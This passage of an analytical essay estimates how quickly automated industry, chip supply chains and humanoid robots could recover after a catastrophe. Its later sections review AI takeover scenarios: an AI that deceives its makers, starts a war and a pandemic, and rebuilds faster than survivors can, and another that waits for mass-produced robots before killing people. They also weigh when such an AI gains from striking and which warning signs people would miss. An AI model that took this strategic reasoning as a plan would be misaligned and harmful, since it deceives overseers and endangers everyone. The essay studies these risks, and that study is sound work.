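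Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that the series was about an economy already arranged for rapid growth. He argued that chips would be a small part of the capital such an economy needed, even at pessimistic prices, and that it could make up for long lead times by producing more in the chip sector. He added that he had not studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he gave each industry its own construction time and added a start-up delay for industries such as semiconductors, and the growth rate hardly changed. But he assumed that AI would reduce those delays to the shortest yet achieved.

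An engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States was much less optimistic in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*. The engineer imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do all office work at ten times human speed, along with capable humanoid robots. Even then, production of advanced chips might grow by only 17% or 18% a year over the next two or three years, compared with 14% without them. A new plant takes two to four years to build. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and each takes months to assemble. A wafer can also spend months in production, so engineers have to wait to learn whether a change has worked.

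The engineer called the growth figure a guess, and it covers a much shorter period than several doublings would take. But the reasons behind it concern time rather than money, so they still apply even though chips make up a small share of total capital. A shortage of a cheap input can stop production, as a shortage of valves did at Toyota.

Recovery would depend heavily on whether the firms that equip chip plants had survived. Suppose these firms normally make enough equipment each year to add 14% to chip capacity. If a shock destroyed 90% of the chip plants but none of the equipment makers, the equipment makers could replace the lost capacity in about six and a half years. If it also destroyed 90% of the equipment makers, and the whole supply chain could grow by only 14% a year, recovery would take more than 17 years. Older chips could run many of the machines in the meantime, and surviving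 data centres would keep working until their own parts wore out.

### Getting started from today's economy

No economy could immediately grow at its Von Neumann rate. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and has few of the machine tools needed to make more machine tools. Binder modelled the transition as a planning problem with 71 sectors. In every period, a planner divides each sector's output between consumption and new capacity. In Binder's main scenarios, people's consumption never falls below today's level.

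He found that electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because an economy growing at full speed needs much more of both than the United States now makes. Power would take longer to double because it is already a large sector and its plants are expensive. A shock that destroyed half the machine shops might therefore delay industry less than one that destroyed half the power stations.

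In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they gave this trend little weight because production was still tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, at about 570,000 a year, was doubling only every eight years.

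They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, making demand nearly unlimited. As a first guide, they looked at how much faster production grew in past emergencies.

| Product | Yearly growth before the emergency | Yearly growth during it |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
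| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold |

In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. If robot production accelerated as much after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, manufacturers would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The Soviet Union is probably the best guide of the four for a damaged economy, because it is the only country in the table that was losing much of its own industry at the time. Its acceleration was at the bottom of the range, at about 1.4 times.

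Denain and Rivière also estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

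Most parts would be easy to get, but high-precision reducers would not. These gears let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six, so the current supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if it all went to them. But making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making, and Chinese firms are already expanding production. The study's forecast, which accounts for both factories and parts, is that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable three years after the surge in demand, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making more than 15 million a year would require things to go unusually well.

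These figures assume that human engineers and workers run the whole expansion, so they describe how fast partly automated industry could supply robots. A pandemic could slow it by killing the people who build the factories. Losing reducer plants might matter less at first. If a shock destroyed 90% of them, the rest could still supply enough reducers for 50,000 humanoids a year, three times the number made in 2025, though makers of other robots would want the same gears. Many suppliers are in the same Chinese industrial regions, so one disaster could hit many of them at once.

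Robots might also remain unable to do some tasks. Binder argues that this would not limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. By the same arithmetic, half the workforce could support ten times the old output. Jones and Tonetti are less hopeful, since in their model the tasks that nobody has automated hold back everything else. After a catastrophe, recovery would depend heavily on which tasks these were. If one was repairing high-voltage equipment, thousands of former shop assistants could not replace electricians who had died until someone trained them.

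These forecasts estimate how fast industry could grow, not whether anyone would try to grow it that fast. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

### Starting from a damaged economy

Binder's simplest model of the transition can give a rough recovery time. An ordinary economy, with human workers, invests part of its output in a new automated sector. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so it grows at its own rate while the ordinary economy keeps adding to it. If a shock has shrunk the ordinary economy, the time until the automated sector alone produces as much as the whole economy did before the shock is

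t = ln(1 + rv/(sf)) / r

Here r is the growth rate of automated capital, v is the value of the capital stock in years of output, f is the fraction of the ordinary economy that survives, and s is the share of its output that it invests in automation. The model assumes that no automated capital exists at the start and that the ordinary economy does not recover by itself.

With a doubling time of one year, r is 0.69. If v is 3 and s is 10%, an undamaged economy takes about 4.5 years to build an automated sector as large as itself. If only a fifth of the economy survives, reaching that size takes 6.7 years. The delay is only a little more than two years because most of the growth comes from the automated sector reinvesting its own output. Counting what the ordinary economy still produces would shorten recovery by only three or four months.

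These numbers are illustrative. They assume that full automation is already technically possible when the shock happens and that no part of the supply chain is missing. They also depend heavily on the inputs, as the table shows.

| Case, with a fifth of the economy surviving | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| Doubling in one year, 10% of output invested in automation | 6.7 years |
| Doubling in one year, 1% invested | 10 years |
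| Doubling in two years, 10% invested | 11.5 years |
| Doubling in one year, 10% invested, some automated capital survives | 4.1 years |

In the last case, the surviving automated capital is worth 5% of the old economy's capital stock. It saves more than two and a half years because it can start reproducing immediately. A small but complete set of automated factories that survived the shock would therefore be very valuable to its owner.

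Clark's Cold War estimate provides a rough comparison with recovery by people. In his more austere case, 56% of the economy survives, and steady growth from the first year to the tenth would take American output past its pre-war level after a little over seven years. For the same surviving share, the formula gives an automated recovery time of about 5.3 years, so starting from scratch with robots would be only about two years faster. If only 20% survived, human-run industry growing at Clark's rate would need about 17.5 years, compared with 6.7 for the automated sector. The gap is much larger after a worse shock because automated industry grows much faster.

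Clark's estimate and the formula both assume that institutions still work, so neither gives a reliable date. But the comparison suggests that automated industry could recover modestly faster than human society after a large war and much faster after a near-total collapse, provided that machines could run the whole supply chain.

### Why a catastrophe might slow the rebuilding

An actual recovery might take longer, most obviously because some inputs would be missing. Binder's 2017 tables group millions of products into about 400 industries, so they cannot show that one special grease or bearing comes from a single plant. His basic calculation also ignores trade, treating imported goods as if American plants could make them. After a global shock, a country that could no longer buy these goods abroad might have to design and build the plants first. If it took three years to start making one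 essential import and stocks lasted one year, growth could stop for two years, extending the recovery from 6.7 years to 8.7.

The starting conditions could also be worse. A rich country can easily invest 10% of its output in automation, but a country that had lost four fifths of its output might need nearly all of what remained for food and fuel. If the ordinary economy failed Winter's test of viability, it could keep shrinking, and f would then fall while the automated sector was still too small to help.

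Damage to the power supply would especially slow rebuilding, because electricity is among the slowest sectors to expand even in an undamaged economy. A country that lost half its power stations would have to double what was left to restore its capacity. Binder's four-year estimate for doubling electricity assumes that every other sector can supply parts throughout, but after the shock many of them would be short of electricity. Demand might have fallen, though, if many of the customers had died.

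### Why it might speed it up

A pandemic would leave factories standing, so industry could recover without doubling all its plants and equipment. Suppose a country with 12 million factory workers loses a third of them, or 4 million. A robot that works day and night covers the hours of about four people, so a million suitable robots could replace the lost workers. At the low end of the production rates that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable three years after a surge in demand, making a million robots would take eight months. The robot factories would need people too, and today's humanoids cannot yet do most factory work. But once robots could do these jobs, using them to staff idle plants would be far cheaper than building new plants.

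Salvage would also help, though perhaps less than expected. Binder tested an economy that could dismantle buildings and machines it did not need for growth and reuse their components. Even with perfect recovery of every component, electricity doubled only a few months sooner. People were still using most of the capital, and much of the surplus was housing, which is of little use for making machines. After a catastrophe with many deaths, far more offices, shops and cars would be available for salvage. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so crews could strip cable from empty buildings instead of reopening a mine.

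Investing more of the economy's output in an emergency could save about a year. In the transition model, with half-year construction delays, electricity takes 5.3 years to double if the economy invests 30% of its output and 4.3 years if it invests 50%. Investing more than about 70% has no further effect, because the industries that make machines cannot expand faster. Cutting rations to invest beyond that level would increase hunger without speeding up the recovery.

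A damaged economy could also return to older production methods. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the method to American tables since 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved over that period. Industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive machinery, and an economy with plenty of robot workers would need less of it. A steel mill from 1947 employed more people but tied up less capital for each tonne of steel, so a robot economy could build one like it sooner. Binder estimates that output could double every four to eight months if older methods were combined with better management, cheaper equipment and no offices for human staff. At that speed, repairing a 90% loss would take about 14 to 27 months.

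The robots and computers would still have to come from modern factories, since nobody in 1947 knew how to make them. Human survivors, too, could copy the older steel mill. If a shock destroyed many machines but spared most people, the survivors would have enough workers for it, which would narrow the gap between their recovery and that of automated industry.

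## What automated industry would still need from people

Forecasts that automated industry could double in a year assume that machines can already do every task in the supply chain, including repairing one another. If even a few essential tasks still needed people, a shock that killed those people could stop the recovery. Experts' estimates of when machines could do all of these tasks differ by decades.

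### Self-sufficient AI and its weaker versions

Ajeya Cotra describes AI as self-sufficient if it could survive and keep growing if everyone died. Its robots would have to keep today's data centres running, mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that such AI might exist within five years, and that it was more likely than not to exist within ten.

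AI could be capable of all this before companies use it throughout the supply chain, but Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If a supplier automated too slowly, an AI company could try to take over that part of the supply chain. This seems more plausible for chip plants than for the thousands of firms that make valves, grease and cable.

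In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a scale of how much a sector depends on people. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce even a little without human help. They reach "parity" when removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work on farms.

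Even if automated industry could run adequately without people, it would recover only if it built new capital faster than its old capital wore out. In one set of values from the growth models, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and a tenth of the capital wears out. If removing people cut output by 90%, industry could replace only half the capital it lost, even if it reinvested all its output. The capital stock could grow only if output fell by less than 80%. With a 70% fall, the stock would take about 14 years to double. By comparison, a human-run economy in the Solow model regains its old output five or six years after losing half its machines.

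Most catastrophes would leave survivors, so it also matters how many people automated industry would need and how skilled they would have to be. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only about a thousand unskilled people, wearing cameras and earpieces so that AI systems could tell them what to do. Lee thought tens of millions of people would be needed. He agreed that an AI-run society that relied on human hands could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything.

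Lee's main reason was that the remaining tasks would be scattered across the world. If robots did 99% of the work at a Chilean mine, someone would still have to be there to do the rest. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, but knew of no detailed account of who does what.

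If a pandemic killed a third of the world's people, ten million workers would be fewer than one in 500 of the survivors. Finding that many willing people might be fairly easy, but getting them to thousands of mines and substations would be hard if ships and telephones had stopped working. The skills required would probably matter more than the number of workers, because a survivor might learn to load a robot in a morning but not to repair a high-voltage transformer.

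### Why Lee expects a much longer wait

Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. He based this partly on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he had visited a university where Starship ran small delivery robots on the pavements, and had thought they would soon be everywhere. The company had grown a lot since then, but the robots had not spread nearly as far as he expected. Lee did not think they needed any major breakthrough in hardware. He suspected that reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profits had held them back.

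Humanoid robots have a harder job. They need to match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. They also need to be durable. Lee described a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype as capable as a person to hundreds of millions of affordable, easily repaired robots.

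He also expects firms to have little reason to remove the last few workers. It is often cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it boxes of parts than to buy a robot that can walk. Competition could therefore lead firms to automate 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. Of Lee's arguments, this may matter most for recovery, because it applies even if engineers could automate everything. In normal times, firms gain little from being able to operate after all their workers have died.

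Cotra replied that current humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many varied tasks at around the same time, much as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. She also thinks that very capable AI systems might skip today's robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought AI might eventually develop such machines, but that it could take decades.

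The two agree more about software than their forecasts suggest. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He also accepted that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if other machines had bigger knobs. Much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to build enough durable robots and deploy them throughout the supply chain.

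Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (September 2026) dated robotics' "GPT-3 moment" to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model trained to generate robot movements. Language models took about five years to get from GPT-3 to capable coding agents. If robotics took the same time, it would reach a similar stage in 2028, though Lee did not make that prediction. Even with better software, the motor in a robot's elbow would still wear out.

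### If every chip worker vanished

Lee asked what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because much of the industry's expertise is tacit. For example, an engineer in Taiwan might know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a fault that no manual mentions.

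Cotra gave two reasons why AI might avoid this problem. Companies might already have trained AI systems to do the engineer's job, because automating it would be profitable. Or the systems might be capable enough to study the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubted that replacing a plant's staff would be hugely profitable unless it also made the plant run much faster. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from opening more plants, since AI companies already wanted more chips than TSMC could make and trained staff were scarce. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that tacit knowledge was the main obstacle to building them. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that firms might have less incentive to automate the many products further up the supply chain. Cotra again relied on general-purpose robots in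 her answer.

Trial and error could be slow even for a very fast AI system. If finding the right settings for a chip plant took ten successive attempts, and each wafer took three months to process, the work would take two and a half years. An AI system could test many settings in parallel, but only if the plant already worked well enough to process the wafers. Training AI systems before a disaster would avoid much of this delay, as long as their records and the computers that ran them survived.

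### The case with no survivors

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well. The group was responding to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

Without people, the grid would fail. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI models would also wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. A few firms in different parts of the world control each step in making new ones, and their engineers learn much of the work through experience. Other organisations have struggled to copy these firms.

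The AI might be able to learn all this, but AI Impacts argued that it could not be confident of success without practising. Practising on a chip plant or a power grid would be much harder to hide from people than a secret plan. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since most people have capable hands and still have to learn a trade. The AI could try to persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need the cooperation of people all over the world.

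The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore needs to survive. An AI without such goals might not care about its own destruction, though it would also have less reason to seize power by killing people.

One reader objected that AI Impacts had overlooked obvious ways to reduce these difficulties. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described one. He imagines that everyone has died but an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a chip, with a solar panel and two robots it can control remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build simple new robots from scrap. Byrnes argues that solar panels work for 30 years and that GPUs can last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He accepts that rebuilding a chip industry would take a long time, but thinks the AI would have that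 time.

Power failures threaten this plan less than they threaten an AI that needs the grid. Many home solar systems switch off during a blackout, but Byrnes thinks a good electrical engineer could get around this with car batteries and wire. A more serious problem is that a robot made from old car parts would probably be clumsier than the robot that built it. If each generation were less precise than the last, the original robots might wear out before their successors could do useful work.

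Byrnes also thinks the AI could make chips with electron-beam lithography, which can draw very fine patterns and uses machines he considers far easier to build than the most advanced ones now in use. These machines are too slow for ordinary mass production, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and precise parts for the machines.

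### How long salvaged hardware would last

AI Impacts and Byrnes both accept that an AI without people would eventually have to replace its hardware. To survive, it would need to start making replacements before its salvaged stock wore out.

If chips wear out only while they are running, the stock lasts for

t = S × T / N

years, where S is the number of salvaged chips, T is the working life of each in years, and N is the number running at once. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds of millions of usable GPUs, so suppose the AI collects 100 million. For their working life, we can use six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range, and 20 years, a cautious reading of Byrnes's "decades". The table shows how long the chips would last if the AI needed a million robots to rebuild industry.

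| Chips needed to control each robot | Chips running at once | Stock lasts, with a six-year life | Stock lasts, with a 20-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 600 years | 2,000 years |
| 20 | 20 million | 30 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 100 million | 6 years | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 100 million, enough for only 10,000 robots | 6 years | 20 years |

The longest times are unrealistic because stored chips also deteriorate. Rooftop solar panels age even when unused, so by Byrnes's figure many would need replacing after about 30 years. The AI would therefore have roughly six to 30 years to start making replacements.

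Suppose restarting chip production took 20 years, which fits Lee's guess of decades. With 100 chips per robot, the AI would run out of chips 14 years before production restarted on AI Impacts' figure, and just as it restarted on Byrnes's. With 20 chips per robot, it would have about ten years to spare on either figure. How much computing each robot needs could therefore matter more than the disputed lifetime of a GPU. Byrnes acknowledges that some people expect each robot to need 10,000 GPUs or more, though he thinks human-level intelligence will need far less computing.

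New plants would have to make chips as fast as the old ones failed. To keep 20 million chips running, an AI would have to make over 3 million a year if each lasted six years, or 1 million a year if each lasted 20. Slow electron-beam machines would have to reach that rate before the stock of working chips ran out.

The type of catastrophe would also change the result. A pandemic would leave nearly all the chips intact. If a nuclear war destroyed 90% of them, the remaining 10 million could run only half a million robots at 20 chips each, leaving no spares. If many people survived, they would want the same solar panels and batteries that the robots use, though some might be willing to do the repairs.

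### What robots can do in late 2026

All of these plans depend on robots that can do unfamiliar physical work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, November 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid succeeded 96% of the time at picking loose metal brackets from bins and placing them in the right containers, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

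Abel (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that people make almost no mistakes at this job, so a 4% failure rate would matter on a car line. The trial is also hard to interpret because Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the line speed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, and could write notes and code as it practiced. It then used those notes and code as it attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

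The results varied greatly between tasks. Every model could walk the robot to its destination, and GPT-6.2 Astra always fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Real robots also fail at most of the hardest tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, reports that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark. Each success took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in computing. If progress continued at the pace since September 2026, the best model would complete about nine in ten within a year, in about three minutes each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster trend rests on only three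 months of data, but performance on precision tasks also improved sharply in that time, after no measurable progress in the year to August.

Slow responses and reliance on communications links could limit the use of AI models that control robots after a disaster. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an earlier version of Astra paused for seconds between movements, reacted poorly to sudden changes and was far too large to run on board a robot. A robot that relied on it would stop if its connection to a data centre failed.

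*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a smaller model that runs on the robot itself and can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. This could help anyone building robots from salvaged parts, since each robot's body might be slightly different.

### The skills that repair needs

The most important repair skill that robots lack is probably handling flexible things. A robot that cannot put laundry into a drum may also struggle to thread a cable through a wall, fit a hose or seat a rubber seal. The helpers who restored the Naka chip plant after the 2011 earthquake did a lot of this kind of work. eesel's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that, in Google DeepMind's tests, a two-fingered gripper succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions, while a five-fingered hand sealed a plastic bag only 40% of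 the time. Robots may therefore learn to replace a rigid circuit board well before they can rewire the cabinet that holds it.

Repair robots also have to notice when something has gone wrong and try another approach, often in poor light. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes simulated tests in which all four language models did worse when their camera images were noisy or partly blocked. When the testers removed the record of earlier attempts, GPT-6 Astra picked up a block but kept repeating the same failed placement. In another test, a model recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles. An experienced mechanic knows thousands of such hints, many of which nobody has written down.

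Small failure rates add up over a long repair. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot gets each right 96% of the time, it has a 44% chance of finishing without a mistake. It can pick up a dropped bracket and try again, but if it strips a thread or cracks a circuit board, it has to find another part.

Repairs also have to be quick compared with the time between breakdowns. Suppose each robot works for seven days before it fails, as in one of Lee's examples, and another robot then spends a day fixing it. After accounting for broken robots and those doing repairs, 75% of the fleet is available for other work. If each repair takes four days, only 27% is available. If it takes seven days, the robots can only repair one another, even with unlimited spare parts.

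## How a faster machine recovery changes threat models

An AI system or a state would gain from a global catastrophe only if its own industry recovered before anyone could stop it. Its machines would have to keep running after the shock, or soon restart, and then multiply faster than the survivors could rebuild. The AI system or state would also have to use this industrial lead to take control. Whether the machines can restart depends on how many essential tasks still need people. Recovery speed matters mainly in the race to rebuild that follows. The best-known scenarios differ on whether the shock comes before or after automated industry grows, which changes how much that race matters.

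### An AI that causes the collapse first

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, an AI called U3 secretly gains control of its maker's data centres. By 2026 it has enormous computing power but almost no physical power, because people outnumber robots a million to one. Rival AI systems are catching up, and U3 expects governments and companies to take too long to hand over their armies and factories, so it plans to wreck society and then "industrialize from the ashes faster than its competitors".

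U3 stores batteries, chips, excavators and manufacturing machines at bases on every major continent. It tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their long-range missiles, then starts a pandemic. Recruits it has protected from infection come to the bases and make simple goods such as radios, cameras and protective suits. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's people are alive. U3 is building nuclear power stations by 2029, and robots outnumber human labourers by 2031.

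Clymer wrote that the story was not a prediction and that his guesses about the details were probably far from right. Its pandemic begins in June 2026, which has now passed, but its logic does not depend on the dates. The story is the clearest published example of an AI counting on a faster recovery.

In the story, the remaining armies weaken because they cannot find experts to repair their equipment, while U3's supply chains grow. But U3 would need experts too. One reader objected that 3% of humanity could not keep the necessary industry running, so the AI would soon stop working. There may be enough survivors, since 3% of the world is about 240 million people, and even Timothy B. Lee thought AI would need only tens of millions. Missing skills are a bigger problem. If 20 people in the world can do an essential job, and each has a 3% chance of surviving, there is a 46% chance that at least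 one of them does. With ten such jobs, the chance of still having someone for every job is about one in 2,500.

U3 could improve these odds by protecting the specialists in advance, or by learning their jobs before the attack. In the story, it recruits criminal groups and cult leaders because they are easy to manipulate, but they would be of limited use in a chip plant.

The pace is also hard to believe. One robot for every million people is about 8,000 robots. If 100 million survivors were working, robots would have to multiply 12,500-fold in about four and a half years to outnumber them, doubling every four months. That is the fastest rate in Binder's most optimistic estimate, which assumes an undamaged economy. People would build many of the early robots, so growth could at first be faster than robots alone could manage. But restoring one chip plant at Naka took more than 2,000 helpers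 from firms that were still in business.

U3 could still win with slower growth, as long as it replaced its equipment sooner than its opponents could replace theirs. If the survivors could make nothing more complicated than a rifle, even an AI that took 20 years to rebuild its industry might face little resistance.

### Building the robots first

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, has an ending in which an AI attacks humanity only after robots are being mass-produced. By late 2027, the AI could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs human builders through phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. The scenario estimates that the zones' economy would double in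 about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with the outside economy. The AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

*Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humans once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Recovery speed hardly matters in this scenario, because the attack kills people but leaves the robots and factories intact. However, if the AI had overlooked a few essential tasks that still needed people, its power stations and data centres would eventually fail.

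An AI with a choice would probably prefer to build the robots before attacking. Suppose it has a 30% chance of rebuilding if it attacks now, and a 90% chance of surviving if it attacks once robots run the economy. Waiting is better if it has more than a one-in-three chance of reaching that point before people discover it or a rival displaces it. Clymer's AI attacks early because it thinks its chances of lasting that long are poor.

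The order also affects what people could notice beforehand. The signs in this table are inferences from the two stories.

| | Collapse first, as in Clymer's story | Robots first, as in AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots before the attack | Several thousand | Many millions |
| Time from preparations to attack | A few months | About two years |
| Possible warning signs | Unexplained stocks of industrial equipment; firms whose staff never meet their managers; a military crisis based on doubtful intelligence | Whole supply chains running without people; most new factories making equipment for more factories |
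| Why people might ignore them | Each has an ordinary explanation | They look like prosperity |

Counting robots would give no warning of an attack like U3's. In AI 2027, the robot build-up is public and lasts for years, but people trust the AI more with each week that it does nothing wrong. By the time the evidence is overwhelming, they can no longer act on it.

### Who gains if both sides lose 90%

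Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of industrial capital, and a shock destroys 90% of each rival's capital. One rival's industry is fully automated and doubles every year, while the other's relies on human workers and doubles every 30 years. The last column of the table shows an attacker that wrongly believed its industry could run without people.

| Years after the shock | Fully automated industry | Human-run industry | Attacker whose industry still needs people |
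|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3.3 | 100 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 12.6 | 6.0 |

The automated side returns to its old level in 3.3 years, while the human-run side takes about 100. The mistaken attacker never recovers, because losing the people it needed cuts the output of its remaining capital by 90%. If each unit of capital normally produces half a unit a year and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the stock shrinks by 5% a year even if the attacker reinvests everything. After ten years, the attacker has less than half as much capital as its rival.

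A thirty-year doubling time is pessimistic for people who are rebuilding. At the growth rate in Clark's more austere Cold War estimate, human-run industry would regain its old level in about 25 years. In the Solow model, it would take about ten years if all the workers survived. In either case, the automated side would still be far ahead by then.

But the automated side would have been just as far ahead without the shock. After ten years of peace, it would have 102,400 units and its rival 126, the same ratio as in the table. A shock that destroys the same share of each side's units leaves their relative growth unchanged and sets the automated side back by 3.3 years. Faster recovery alone is therefore not a reason to cause a catastrophe.

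An attacker would need some other reason not to wait. For example, its rival might be about to copy the technology, bomb the robot factories or shut down the AI that runs them. A shock could leave the rival too weak to do any of this for a few years, and faster recovery would make the attacker's own losses easier to bear. Clymer's story describes this situation.

Uncertainty should also discourage an attacker. If it were 99% sure that it had automated each of 100 essential tasks, it would still probably have missed at least one. It cannot easily test the whole system without removing the people. A cautious attacker would wait until it was more certain, but one that expected to lose everything soon might attack anyway.

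### A disaster nobody planned

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how even a disaster not caused by AI could lead to a permanent loss of control. He imagined a society that relies on automated systems to run companies, police forces and armies. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence. They behave well at first because useful and harmless systems get more responsibility.

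Eventually, society would be unable to recover if many of the systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to behave well, since they could do better by competing for control after a collapse. Christiano thought the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A society that is slowly losing its ability to recover will first fail to recover when something else has already weakened it. As conditions changed, some automated systems would fail in situations unlike those in their training. Their failures would disrupt other systems, and frightened people would make matters worse.

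In this argument, recovery speed matters because the machines must be restored before people run out of supplies. Suppose a city needs 40% of its normal supplies to keep functioning, and people working by hand can provide 60%. The city can survive an automation failure of any length. If manual capacity has fallen to 20%, the city falls short by 20% of a normal week's supplies each week, so a store of one normal week's supplies lasts five weeks. At 5% manual capacity, the store lasts less than three weeks. As people lose the ability to do the work themselves, they can therefore recover only from smaller disasters, even if automation makes everyday failures rarer.

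After the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid and Norsk Hydro, enough people could still operate the equipment by hand. Christiano found it hard to see how people could stay able to cope without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on fragile machines. He also worried that a society good at fixing small failures might never have a medium-sized one as a warning.

One reader objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would have an incentive to police one another. This objection is good as long as those systems need human technicians and a working economy for their power and parts, but weaker if they could rebuild by themselves. Christiano expected that people would probably align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. No past disaster can be used to test his argument, because none has struck a society that depended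 on systems like these.

### How hard extinction would be

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed sceptical study. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove its starting hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change.

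They concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. They judged extinction by pandemic plausible but very hard to achieve, because communities would isolate themselves. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could.

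The team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
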